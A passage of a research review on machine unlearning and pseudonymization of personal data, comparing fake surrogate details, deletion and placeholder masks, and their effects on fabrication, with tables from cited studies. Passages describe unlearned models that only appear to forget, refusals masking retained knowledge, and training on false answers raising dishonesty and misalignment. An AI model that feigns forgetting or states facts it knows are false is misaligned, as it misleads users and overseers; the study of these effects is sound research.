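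| Pair | Original | After WHP+ | After DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.75% | 40.58% | 15.94% |
| 2 | 72.50% | 32.50% | 12.50% |
| 3 | 57.35% | 20.59% | 22.06% |
| 4 | 100% | 18.18% | 18.18% |
| 5 | 48.72% | 71.79% | 25.64% |
| Average | 74.26% | 36.73% | 18.86% |

For the third and fourth pairs, WHP+ reduced accuracy to about chance. For the fifth, accuracy rose after the training that was supposed to make the model forget, and the researchers do not explain why. Without that pair, the average after WHP+ would be 28 percent instead of 36.73 percent. The true facts were partly recoverable for some people, but the reported average depends heavily on two of them.

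Training also raised the average probability that the model gave to the false option taken from the substitute passages, from 3 percent to 29 percent. An attacker could therefore learn something about which false details a developer had used.

The DF-MCQ result needs some caution because the method trains on multiple-choice questions, so a multiple-choice test favors it. In the yes-or-no test, the model accepted 78 percent of the true claims but only 58 to 66 percent of the false ones. Some knowledge may have survived, or the true claims may have been more plausible. For example, a model could guess an Italian birthplace from the name Benedetto Varchi even if the name never appeared in its training data.

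Refusals alone would be even weaker evidence of forgetting. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlearners Can Lie* that a method that trains models to answer "I don't know" could produce many refusals while leaving much of the knowledge in place. They therefore propose asking a second time to see whether the model still refuses. They still consider a made-up answer more misleading to users than an admission of uncertainty.

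### Removing a fact or burying it

Sun and colleagues describe a model's knowledge as a network of links, like the one between Varchi and his birthplace. In their terms, unlearning removes the link, while obfuscation keeps it and adds false links, such as one from Varchi to New York, that make the true answer harder to find. The model could still give the true answer if it were asked the right question or given a list of options that excludes most of the false ones.

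They count a fact as removed if the model is as uncertain about the answer as a model trained on the same data without that fact. They expect an obfuscated model to be less uncertain than that, because it has shifted its confidence from the truth to a limited set of fakes. The multiple-choice results fit this description. Llama's average uncertainty was 0.26 bits originally, 1.59 after WHP+ and 2.32 after DF-MCQ, the maximum for five options.

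But maximum uncertainty isn't necessarily the right target. A model trained without any text about Varchi would probably still assign a higher probability to an Italian birthplace than to a German one. Sun and colleagues did not train such a model for comparison, so they could not check whether DF-MCQ met their own definition or made the model more uncertain than it would have been without that text.

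They also concede that there is no sharp boundary between removal and obfuscation. They argue that with enough different fakes, no answer would stand out, and it would be easier for the model to drop the true link than to memorize every false one. They consider this impractical for open-ended questions because there are so many possible answers.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that it may take fewer fakes than that. With 20 stand-ins, their version of Llama 2 indicated on more than 90 percent of questions that the information was unavailable. With one stand-in, it described Varchi as a Swiss-Italian physician and naturalist, but with 20 it apologized and responded that it could find no information on him.

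A simplified example shows how averaging can have this effect. Suppose that for each stand-in, the model has a 30 percent chance of declining to give a birthplace and a 70 percent chance of naming one particular town, which is different for each stand-in. Averaged over 20 stand-ins, each town has a probability of 70/20 = 3.5 percent, while declining stays at 30 percent. Declining becomes the most likely response because it is the only one that all the predictions share.

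This qualifies the earlier conclusion that random surrogates reduce a model's confidence without teaching it to abstain. If a chat model already has some tendency to decline, spreading its confidence over many false answers can be enough to make it decline. Raw training text with a random birth date in each document doesn't provide a shared alternative like declining.

However, the number of stand-ins can't be the whole explanation. In one comparison by Liu and colleagues, a model trained using WHP+ with a single stand-in abstained on 82 percent of questions, compared with 9.23 percent in Sun and colleagues' study. The two groups used different Llama models and described the training passages differently. The same method may make one model fabricate and another abstain, so neither figure is a good basis for predicting how other chatbots will behave.

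Fake facts that contradict each other may also hide the truth less well. In *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested counterfactual tuning on 200 public figures, many more than Sun and colleagues used. After training on false passages, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on questions about these people fell from 92 to 62 percent, and Mistral-7B's fell from 80 to 65 percent. A different counterfactual method reduced both to 28 percent.

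Ye and colleagues noticed that the false passages often contradicted each other, for example by giving the novelist Stephen King two different birthplaces. They built a consistent false profile for each person, generated 500 passages from it and discarded any that didn't match it. In this experiment, accuracy was 49 percent after training on the conflicting passages and 38 percent after training on the consistent ones. Mixing the two worked no better than using the conflicting passages alone, even when 90 percent of the passages were consistent.

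This agrees with the earlier deduction that a repeated fake displaces the truth more effectively than a series of different fakes. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because the fakes that best protect the true details are probably also the ones a model will repeat most confidently. Ye and colleagues did not test how confidently the model repeats the fakes, since for the targets they measured only the loss of correct answers, but they did find more fabrication on unrelated subjects.

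### When the model never learned the truth

All of these experiments started with a model that already knew something about the people involved. If a tool replaces every mention of a detail before training, no question can recover the real detail, but the model also has no earlier knowledge for the fake one to override.

The timing also differs. WHP+ trains a finished chatbot intensively on passages about two people, and the chatbot answered yes more often as the training became more intensive. In a large corpus, the replaced details would be scattered among trillions of other tokens, and the developer would later train the model to answer some questions and decline others. That later training should help more with random fakes than with consistent ones.

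When a tool has replaced someone's details in the training data, the fair comparison is also different. It is with a model that saw a blank or no document at all, rather than one that knows the truth, and such a model may fabricate too. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about unlearning in general, arguing that false answers may come from earlier fine-tuning rather than the unlearning, since even a model that never trained on the facts can give them.

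Such answers can pass many unlearning tests for this reason. The tests compare a model with one that never trained on the facts, and a high score means a statistical test finds no clear difference between the two. On the hardest version of one test, which used fictitious authors and Llama 2, Gu, Huang and colleagues' method of using false answers scored 0.63, while teaching the model to respond "I don't know" scored 0.00. In the same kind of test, Liu and colleagues found that their version with 20 stand-ins spread its confidence more evenly than a model that had never trained on the fictitious authors. Their version with one stand-in was closer to that model, although it fabricated more about real people.

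A model that never learned about a person doesn't always produce a convincing falsehood when asked about them. In an example from *Confess What You Know* (2026), a model that had never trained on a fictitious author's details responded with meaningless repetition, while one of the unlearned models made up an attribute. The example covers only one question, and the uninformed models had missed only some fine-tuning on invented authors, rather than all the web pages about a real person.

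Sun and colleagues had no version of Llama trained without text about Varchi, so nobody can tell how many of the false answers after WHP+ came from the fake facts and how many such a model would have given anyway. That model might have declined to give his birthplace, or it might have guessed Florence.

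## Does training on false facts spread fabrication to other subjects?

The false answers described so far concern people whose details were replaced, or their namesakes. Replacement would be a much bigger problem if it also taught a model to make things up about everyone else. Ye and colleagues trained models on false passages about public figures to make the models forget the true facts. They report that the models also did worse on a general test of hallucination, an effect they call hallucination spillover.

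### Three ways of forgetting

Ye and colleagues compared seven unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using the same 200 public figures as targets. Suppression methods make true text about a person less probable without supplying a replacement. Refusal methods teach the model to decline questions about the person. Counterfactual methods supply false passages or answers. Some refusal and counterfactual methods train the model to imitate the new text directly, while others train it to prefer that text to its original answer.

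They then scored each model on HaluEval, a public collection of sound and hallucinated answers. A higher score is better.

| Approach | Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 0.708 | 0.819 |
| Suppression | Gradient ascent | 0.657 | 0.772 |
| Suppression | Negative preference optimization | 0.662 | 0.795 |
| Refusal | Imitating refusals | 0.851 | 0.764 |
| Refusal | Preferring refusals | 0.918 | 0.715 |
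| Counterfactual | Imitating false passages | 0.382 | 0.706 |
| Counterfactual | Preferring false passages | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Counterfactual | Preferring false answers | 0.454 | 0.566 |

On Llama, all three counterfactual methods lowered the HaluEval score by at least 0.25, and suppression lowered it by about 0.05. Refusal training raised it, perhaps because HaluEval's scoring favors models that decline too many questions. The pattern was less clear on Mistral. Training it to prefer false passages caused the largest drop of all, but training it to imitate them lowered the score about as much as training it to prefer refusals.

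Methods that erase more might be expected to do more damage, so Ye and colleagues also calculate a Hallucination Cost:

Hallucination Cost = fall in HaluEval score / fall in accuracy about the targets

Training Llama to prefer false answers lowered its HaluEval score by 0.254 and its accuracy about the targets by 0.643. The ratio of the first drop to the second is about 0.40, compared with 0.11 and 0.08 for the two suppression methods. A method that barely worked can also have a high ratio. Training Mistral to imitate false passages gave a ratio of 0.77, mainly because it lowered accuracy about the targets by only 0.147.

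The counterfactual methods also made the models less accurate on other subjects. Llama's accuracy on questions unrelated to the targets fell from 92 percent to between 41 and 53 percent, compared with 73 to 79 percent after suppression. Ye and colleagues define spillover as a tendency to fabricate that is distinct from ordinary forgetting, but their experiment doesn't separate the two. A model that has lost that much knowledge would probably do worse on HaluEval even if it were no more likely to fabricate.

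### Recognizing a hallucination and producing one

In the standard test in *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a model reads a question and an answer and judges whether the answer contains hallucinated content. One question is about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The correct answer is Conservative, and the hallucinated one is Labour. A model that misses the error hasn't invented anything, though it may lack the knowledge that would keep it from inventing facts.

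The collection has 30,000 examples of this kind, which ChatGPT helped to write, and 5,000 ordinary user requests with ChatGPT's responses. Human annotators found hallucinations in 977 of the 5,000 responses. A model that always answers "no" would score 80.5 percent on this part, and one that always answers "yes" would score 19.5 percent. Several of the models that Li and colleagues tested in 2023 came very close to one of these scores. Two of OpenAI's models scored 80.4 percent, and Vicuna, an open model, scored 19.48 percent.

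A change in how readily a model answers "yes" could therefore produce a large change in its score. If a model answers "yes" to a share y of the 5,000 items, regardless of their content, its expected score is:

score = 0.805 × (1 − y) + 0.195 × y = 0.805 − 0.61y

By this formula, a model that answered "yes" at random 16 percent of the time would score 0.708, Llama's original result, and one that did so 69 percent of the time would score 0.382. Counterfactual tuning has made a version of Llama agree with every claim about the tuning's targets, so it could plausibly also make a model answer "yes" more often on other subjects.

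However, Ye and colleagues may not have used the collection this way. They mention the user requests but don't explain how they scored a refusal, or whether the models judged ChatGPT's responses or wrote their own. The score of 0.918 after refusal training is too high for a model that always answered "yes" or always answered "no". If the models wrote their own responses, the results would be much better evidence of fabrication. As published, the results show that counterfactual tuning made the models less reliable, especially Llama, but not that it made them prone to inventing facts.

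### Contradictory fakes

Ye and colleagues attribute much of the damage to false passages that contradict each other, which they call knowledge conflict. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to Beijing and London as Stephen King's birthplace. Training on a passage that names Beijing raises Beijing's score and lowers London's by the same amount. Training on a passage that names London does the opposite, so the two updates cancel out, at least for that fact.

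The researchers measured how well the gradients of different passages agreed, on a scale from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). Fewer than 10 percent of pairs of true passages had negative scores, compared with nearly half the pairs of false ones. When every false passage about a person followed one consistent profile, the average score rose to 0.694 and almost no pairs had negative scores. Some of that agreement may arise because passages written from one short profile resemble each other.

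Consistent fakes hid the true facts better than contradictory ones but preserved no more of the model's other knowledge. Accuracy on unrelated questions was 57.2 percent after training on contradictory passages and 56.6 percent after training on consistent ones, and scores on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, fell from 47.5 to 44.1 percent. The ratio of unrelated knowledge lost to target knowledge forgotten fell from about 0.80 to 0.65, but only because the model forgot more about the targets. The ratio for suppression was about 0.3.

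So contradictions between the fakes can't explain most of the damage to other knowledge. The researchers didn't report a HaluEval score for the consistent fakes, and it's unclear whether those do less damage to other knowledge.

### Traits inside the model

Other researchers have looked for a general tendency to fabricate in a model's internal activity. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which represent character traits as directions in that activity. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to find one. For the trait "evil", they prompt a model to respond as a malicious character and then as a harmless one. Another model checks that the responses fit. The persona vector is the difference between the averages:

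persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Adding this vector to a model's activity while it writes makes the trait stronger. Researchers can also measure how far training has moved a model along the vector.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable persona vectors in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, after only 0.22 percent of its initial training. Vectors from early in training still affected the finished chatbot. If a tendency to fabricate develops in the same way, the text used in initial training could affect it long before any chat training. But they studied only four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous), not fabrication.

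Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) come closer to the question in *Knowingly Wrong*. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to mathematics problems and to questions about trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. An answer at the mildest level might place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the most extreme level might say it floats in the Gulf of Mexico.

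They then gave the models unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers, those that were harmful or otherwise objectionable. For models trained on mathematics, the rate rose from 4 percent at the mildest level to over 60 percent at the most extreme, with little loss of general ability. In all four subjects, more incorrect training answers also moved the models further towards dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. Of the eight traits measured, these three shifted most, and hallucination shifted less.

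This is evidence that training on false answers in one subject can change a model's behaviour in others. But the researchers measured traits from the models' internal activity on 50 neutral questions and did not count invented facts. A plausible fake birth date is also more like the mildest errors than the absurd ones that did the most harm.

The researchers also trained models to assert single falsehoods, such as Britain having voted to remain in the European Union. The more strongly a model still internally represented the true outcome while asserting the false one, the more misaligned its answers were (correlation 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another). They generated the training answers either by instructing a model to assert the falsehood or by giving it a coherent account of a world where the falsehood was true. Training on answers generated from the coherent account produced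 less misalignment for 11 of 12 facts.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the harm to the conflict between what a model states and what it still represents as true. If they are right, replacing an obscure person's details should cause little of this harm, because the model never learned the true ones. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they kept only facts that the original model already represented as true. Ye and colleagues also chose people whom the models had already learned a lot about.

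### Is it falsity or unfamiliarity?

Training on true facts can also make a model less accurate if the facts are new to it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on questions and correct answers about people, places and works (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024). Before fine-tuning, they tested the model on each question 170 times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer.

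The model learned unknown facts slowly, and its accuracy fell only after it had learned them. When the researchers stopped training early, a model trained only on unknown facts still answered 95.6 percent of questions about the best-known facts correctly. After 50 passes through the data, it answered only 55.8 percent correctly, while a model trained on well-known facts for as long answered 98.4 percent correctly.

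The researchers summarized their results in a formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the examples are unknown, learning all the unknown ones should lower accuracy by 0.5 × 8.3 = 4.15 percentage points. In the experiment, the accuracy of a model trained on a half-and-half set fell from 43.0 percent with early stopping to 38.8 percent after 50 passes.

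The coefficient for unknown facts was −3.0 instead of −8.3 for kinds of questions absent from the training data. Learning where unfamiliar places are could therefore make the model worse at naming the founder of a company, though by much less. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model probably learned to give answers that its existing knowledge did not support. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists later experiments with similar results for longer texts and for individual claims in training data.

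Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues dispute part of that explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They taught a small Qwen model to match invented places with real countries. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. If the model were just learning to answer questions without knowing the answers, both kinds of name should have done the same damage, since both came with unfamiliar facts about invented places.

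Only the realistic names did much harm. After the model trained on a million invented places with realistic names, its accuracy on facts it had known well fell by 39 percentage points from its peak, compared with at most 4 points when the names were codes. With 10,000 places, the researchers also tried replacing one or two parts of the names with pieces of code.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities inside the model | Loss of accuracy |
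|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two parts replaced with code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One part replaced with code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this as interference between memories. In a simplified model of how facts are stored, the effect of one new fact on an old one is:

effect on the old fact = strength of the new answer's push × similarity of the two names

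When a model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, it also becomes more likely to place Milan in Greece, because it represents the two names similarly. Using a random code instead of Bergadena barely changes the answer for Milan, because the code's representation is much less similar to Milan's.

If this carries over to people, realistic surrogates such as Clara Benwick would damage a model's knowledge of real people more than codes such as PERSON184. The damage would depend on how closely the surrogates resemble real names, whether or not the details attached to them were true. But the experiment covered only places and countries, and counted only errors on questions the model had previously answered correctly. It did not test whether the model became more likely to invent answers about people absent from its training data.

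*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in its training data. The model will tend to give a specific birth date if those responses always gave one, and to abstain if they were "I don't know".

Gekhman and colleagues tested this remedy by changing the answers to the unknown examples to "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7 percent of test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. False answers fell from 57 to about 22 percent of all questions, and correct answers fell from 43 to about 36 percent.

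A true birth date for an unfamiliar person may therefore encourage guessing just as much as a false one. No experiment here tests this by comparing true and false details about the same unfamiliar people. Gekhman and colleagues considered using fake facts but decided against it because they worried that these might behave differently from real ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points out that most earlier experiments combined several kinds of knowledge in short question-and-answer tests, which makes the cause harder to isolate.

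### Fictitious biographies that improved accuracy

In one experiment, training on invented people made a model more accurate about real ones. In *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024) wanted to teach Llama-3-8B to write biographies without teaching it to guess. Ordinary fine-tuning on a biography of someone the model doesn't know teaches both, because the model has to produce a birth year it has never learned.

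They separated the two in stages:

1. They trained one adapter, or set of extra weights, on statements about invented people.
2. They froze that adapter and trained a second one to write biographies of the same people. The model already had the facts it needed, so it could use them instead of guessing.
3. They removed the first adapter, along with the invented facts, and asked the model for biographies of real people.

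They also gave the same invented person different facts in different versions of the first adapter. In one version, the model might learn only Avery Linwood's birth year, and in another only the birthplace. The correct biography differed between versions, so the second adapter had to rely on the facts the model had learned in the current version.

The researchers then checked biographies of 183 real people with FActScore.

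| Fine-tuning data | Supported claims | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 32.70% | 20.8 |
| Only real people the model knew | 41.16% | 15.4 |
| Invented people, without the first stage | 15.44% | 20.6 |
| Invented people, with the facts taught first | 45.30% | 16.0 |

Multiplying the two columns gives roughly 14 unsupported claims per biography after training on real people, 17 after ordinary training on invented people, and 9 after the staged method, in which the facts came first. Shorter biographies tend to be more accurate, but the staged method still did best among biographies with similar numbers of claims.

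The third row is probably the best direct evidence that fictitious training text can spread fabrication to real people who never appeared in it. Adding more fictitious data made the results worse with ordinary training but better with the staged method. Part of this gap may come from the training settings, which the researchers chose for the staged method and did not tune for ordinary training. GPT-4 wrote the fictitious biographies, but its style doesn't seem to be the problem, because training on its paraphrases of real biographies gave 34.75 percent.

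Accuracy also rose with the model's familiarity with the people it trained on. It was highest with the staged method, which taught the model about the invented people first, and next highest when the model trained only on real people it knew. It was lower with a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar people, and lowest with invented people it knew nothing about. The same invented biographies produced both the best and the worst results, so fictitious details can't have caused the harm by themselves.

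So it matters whether replaced details match across training stages. Suppose a developer changes Tamsin Orrelby's birth year to 1974 throughout the initial corpus and later fine-tunes the model on a biography that gives the true year, 1968. The true year would be unfamiliar to the model, so training on it could encourage guessing. Using 1974 in both stages would avoid this, but it would teach the model a false birth year for her. Tools such as CuratorKIT, which invent new names for each fine-tuning sample, make every person in those samples unfamiliar, but the effect should be small if the task doesn't require the model to recall anything about them.

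### How much false text would it take?

In all these experiments, the false or unfamiliar material made up a large share of the training data. In their test of consistent fakes, Ye and colleagues trained five times on the 500 false passages about each person, in batches of 16. That is about 156 updates per person, all on false statements. Gekhman and colleagues saw most of the harm after 50 passes through the same examples, and almost none when they stopped after 5 to 10. In initial training, by contrast, a model typically sees most documents only once or a few times.

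A smaller amount of training text can still have some effect. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, added one odd text at a time to otherwise ordinary training data, as one of the eight texts in each batch for 20 to 40 consecutive batches. After learning a text that linked the colour vermilion with joy, a model also began to describe polluted water and human skin as vermilion. The effect was much weaker, but still present, for questions unrelated to colour.

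Sun and colleagues found that texts spread in this way mainly when their key word was surprising. There was very little spread if the model had given the word a probability of at least one in 1,000 before training. A plausible birth year, with a probability of about one in 80, would be well above that threshold. An unusual employer could fall below it, and a model might then name Orrelby's false employer when asked about other people. It would be repeating one falsehood rather than inventing new ones. The fakes in a large corpus would also be far more scattered than one text in every batch.

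Whether a model develops a general habit of fabricating probably depends on the share of details that appear only once in its training data. Replacing a birth date that appears once leaves that share unchanged, but random surrogates raise it by turning repeated facts into one-off details, as described earlier.

Suppose a corpus mentions birth dates 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions give a date that appears nowhere else. If a tool replaces the date in 1 percent of mentions with a random one, about eight of the 800 repeated mentions become one-offs, and the share of one-offs rises from 20 to 20.8 percent. If it replaces 85 percent, the share rises to at least 88 percent. Surrogates that stay consistent across the corpus would keep the share at about 20 percent.

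The general corpora described earlier are nearer the low end, because their developers replaced few biographical facts or none. Replacement in these corpora has therefore probably not made models noticeably more likely to fabricate facts about people in general, though no one has measured it. Dilution is not a complete safeguard. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained on diluted harmful data showed no misbehaviour in general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled that data.

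The risk is higher when a developer fine-tunes a model on a small set of pseudonymized records and asks it to reproduce the details. Kaplan and colleagues found a way to limit the damage to existing knowledge. They first trained a model briefly on facts it already knew and kept a frozen copy. Then they trained the model on unknown facts, penalizing it for moving too far from the copy's predictions. The model learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty, but its accuracy on old ones fell by 2 percentage points instead of about 15.

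## Do deletion and placeholders avoid fabrication?

Deletion and masking add nothing false to the training text, so a model can't learn a fake employer for Tamsin Orrelby from it. But the model can still make one up, because it has learned from thousands of other biographies that a name is usually followed by a birth date, a home town and a job.

Unlearning researchers see this in the models they use for comparison, which they retrain without the data to be forgotten. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) reports one such model's answers to questions about fictitious authors it had never trained on. One question asked for the full name of a leadership writer born in Taipei on 11 May 1991. The deleted answer was Hsiao Yun-Hwa, but the retrained model answered Chien-Ming Li, a plausible name for someone born in Taipei. When another question described the same author by her father's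 job as a civil engineer, the model answered Roshni Rahman. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) treats plausible wrong answers as an expected consequence of removing information. However, the retrained model in *Confess What You Know* produced only repetition, so such answers are not inevitable.

Some guesses are right. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a retrained model often answered questions about deleted authors correctly, probably because those authors resembled the ones still in the training data. All these models had just been fine-tuned on facts about similar authors, which may encourage guessing more than ordinary training does.

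### What a name gives away

A name alone can narrow the possible answers considerably. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) had models infer people's self-reported race from names in Florida and North Carolina voter files. The best accuracy was 84.7 percent on samples balanced between groups. A model that can do this can also produce a likely birthplace or native language from a stranger's name.

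How readily a model guesses also depends on the kind of detail. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked models 3,000 questions about invented people, companies, landmarks and other things, 200 for each of 15 kinds of fact. Any specific answer was a fabrication. For example, when asked for the profession of Busu Bobaka, an invented person, one model answered that he was a YouTuber.

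For each kind of fact, the researchers took real examples and fitted a single formula to the lists of numbers that represent subjects and answers inside the model:

predicted answer = W × subject + b

The same W and b have to work for every subject. They work well for the country a landmark is in and less well for a company's chief executive. Models fabricated answers instead of abstaining more often for the kinds of fact that the formula fitted better, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84 across the four main models. Lu and colleagues suggest that such a formula supplies a plausible answer for any subject, including one absent from the model's training data. The correlation doesn't prove this, and kinds of fact with few possible answers may simply be easier to guess. If the pattern holds for personal details, models would be more likely to guess a deleted nationality than a deleted father's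 name.

### When the surname predicts the answer

In November 2025, Wang, Dong and colleagues tested name-based guessing in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, using 20,000 people invented for the test. Each person had a first, middle and last name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They trained small models on 50 differently worded profiles of each of the first 10,000 people.

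Each surname pointed to particular attributes, much as surnames ending in "kov" often go with a Russian birthplace. A setting called ρ controlled how reliable the clue was. With probability ρ, a person received the value linked to the surname, and otherwise a random one. If there are K possible values, the chance that a person has the linked value is:

ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

With 100 possible birth cities, for example, the chance is 1 percent when ρ is 0, 50.5 percent when ρ is 0.5, and 90.1 percent when ρ is 0.9.

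The researchers then changed the middle names of 2,000 people from the training data to create people who did not exist, and asked the models where the original and altered people were born. They tried several ways of telling recalled answers from invented ones. Some used the model's probabilities, one used its attention (how much it uses each earlier word), and one was a simple classifier applied to its internal activity. Some methods worked well when ρ was 0, but all got worse as ρ rose, and most were unreliable at 0.9. The same thing happened when the researchers further trained an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

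These methods look for signs of uncertainty, but a strong clue leaves a model with little uncertainty. In the example with 100 cities, a perfectly calibrated model would be 90.1 percent confident about a stranger's birthplace. Its answer would pass a 90 percent confidence threshold, and among 1,000 real strangers it would get about 901 birthplaces right and 99 wrong. The test counted every answer about an altered person as a hallucination because that person didn't exist. In a real population, most of these guesses would be correct, and the wrong ones would harm people who don't fit the pattern.

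Wang and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a simplified learner whose output runs from −1 to 1, with values near 0 meaning low confidence. The average correct output is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 where a pattern holds 99 percent of the time, and 0 where there is no pattern. With enough data, a learner that memorizes its examples and also generalizes well approaches these values on cases it has never seen, so any confidence cutoff below 0.98 will accept guesses based on the pattern. A learner that only memorized its examples would avoid this problem but would be useless on new cases.

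The researchers also tested full-sized models, giving GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models short factual questions from the SimpleQA test. They couldn't set ρ for these models, so they measured how often Wikipedia articles mentioned a question's subjects together with the model's answer. When this overlap was greater, models rated their answers as more certain and repeated them more consistently over ten attempts. In the group with the most overlap, most detection methods did barely better than chance on the two smaller models. The confidence averages appear to include correct answers, so they don't show exactly how confident the models were when they were wrong.

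Asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, a model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. On the researchers' scale, "computer scientist" overlapped about eight times as much with the wrong answer as with the right one. The researchers conclude that the link between her profession and the wrong answer overrode the fact about her. But her name also overlapped more with the wrong answer, so her profession may not be the whole explanation.

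Fame alone doesn't seem to cause such errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on 2,925 questions, each a choice between two scientists. The models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. The paper attributes the mistakes to learned links between people and particular institutions, awards or fields.

### Deleting a detail or deleting a person

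Suppose a developer deletes Orrelby's employer everywhere but leaves her name, birth date and town. The model may still learn her name well, and a familiar name can keep a model from declining to answer, as in the experiments by Ferrando and colleagues. If the model then invents an employer, a user who checks her birth date and town and finds both correct has good reason to believe the employer too.

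If the developer deletes every mention of her, the model won't recognize her name and will have no true details to mix with its guesses. Whether it then declines to answer or guesses depends on the model. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about 4,685 people, software tools and other subjects, and told them to respond "unknown" if they did not recognize the name. Some models often did so, while others never did and gave a confident description every time. Of the answers that weren't refusals, about 34 percent contained no specific correct fact beyond what was in the question, though some of these only repeated the question's own description.

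Deleting a single detail therefore probably leaves more misleading text than the other kind of deletion, at least for models that can abstain. No experiment compares the two directly, and the indirect evidence is modest. *HalluLens* (2025) found that models were least sure of their knowledge of places mentioned moderately often. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, warns that models may invent attributes for rarely mentioned people when there is little context to identify them.

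Li and Shi's results for 258 news events offer another rough check. When models showed no recognition of an event, they declined to answer about 29 percent of the time for the half of the events with fewer Wikipedia views and 23 percent of the time for the other half. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and it concerns events rather than people.

Complete deletion is also hard to achieve. If the detector misses a few mentions of Orrelby, the deletion is only partial.

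### What a model learns from a blank

If the training data always has "born [DATE]" after Orrelby's name, the model should learn to produce the placeholder. But if the developer masks her name too, the model learns to put [DATE] after [NAME], and "Orrelby" never appears in the data. A question that uses her real name is then much like a question about someone whose data was deleted. The model might produce the placeholder, or it might guess a date as it would for anyone else.

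Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, show that models learn the placeholders in their training data. They trained models on about two million hospital notes in which markers such as [\*\*Doctor Last Name\*\*] replaced personal details, and separately on a copy with realistic fake details. They then had the two versions of one model fill gaps in the text.

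| Gap to fill | Trained on masked notes | Trained on surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Admission date | [ - 8 - 00 | 2011 - 9 - 9 |
| Name of the doctor delivering a baby | * | Jones |
| Name of a hospital | B s s Hospital - B. | St Mary County Hospital |

The masked version produced brackets and asterisks, fragments of the markers, while the surrogate version supplied a doctor who may have had nothing to do with the birth. These are a few chosen examples from a model that fills gaps rather than answering questions, so they don't show how often models fabricate. They do show the main advantage of masks, which is that a reader can see at once that the brackets and asterisks contain no information.

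A developer might lose this advantage by preventing a chatbot from showing placeholders to users. Blocking [DATE] rescales the probabilities of everything else:

new probability of a date = old probability of the date / (1 − probability of [DATE])

Suppose the model assigns 85 percent probability to [DATE], 12 percent to Orrelby's true birth date because the detector missed some mentions, and 3 percent to all other dates combined. If [DATE] is blocked, the true date has 12/15 = 80 percent of the remaining probability, so the model will probably leak it. If the detector missed nothing and the model assigns 97 percent to [DATE] and 3 percent to other dates, blocking [DATE] leaves only guesses. None of these studies tested such a block. A developer could avoid the problem by training the model to respond "I don't know" wherever it would otherwise produce a placeholder.

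Models also don't always treat masked details in a question as missing information. In *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) gave already trained models questions with the personal details masked. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o noted that information was missing, while Mistral 7B assigned its own values to the \<NAME> tags and kept reasoning.

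### The cost of redaction

Developers who prefer realistic surrogates often argue that deletion and placeholders damage a model's understanding of language. Pal and colleagues found that the damage depends on the task. They trained two small models, BART and GPT-2, on original and masked text and tested each version on the kind of text it was trained on. BART's accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive stayed at 93.7 percent. Its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 85.9 to 83.7 percent, and its score on questions about a supplied passage fell from 74.9 to 57.7.

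The largest losses came from masking the questions given to larger, already trained models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on school mathematics problems fell from 96.9 to 44.6 percent when all sensitive details were masked, but only to 90.1 percent when just names, places and organizations were masked. Full masking removed information needed to solve many of the problems, so these results have little bearing on what a model learns from masked training text.

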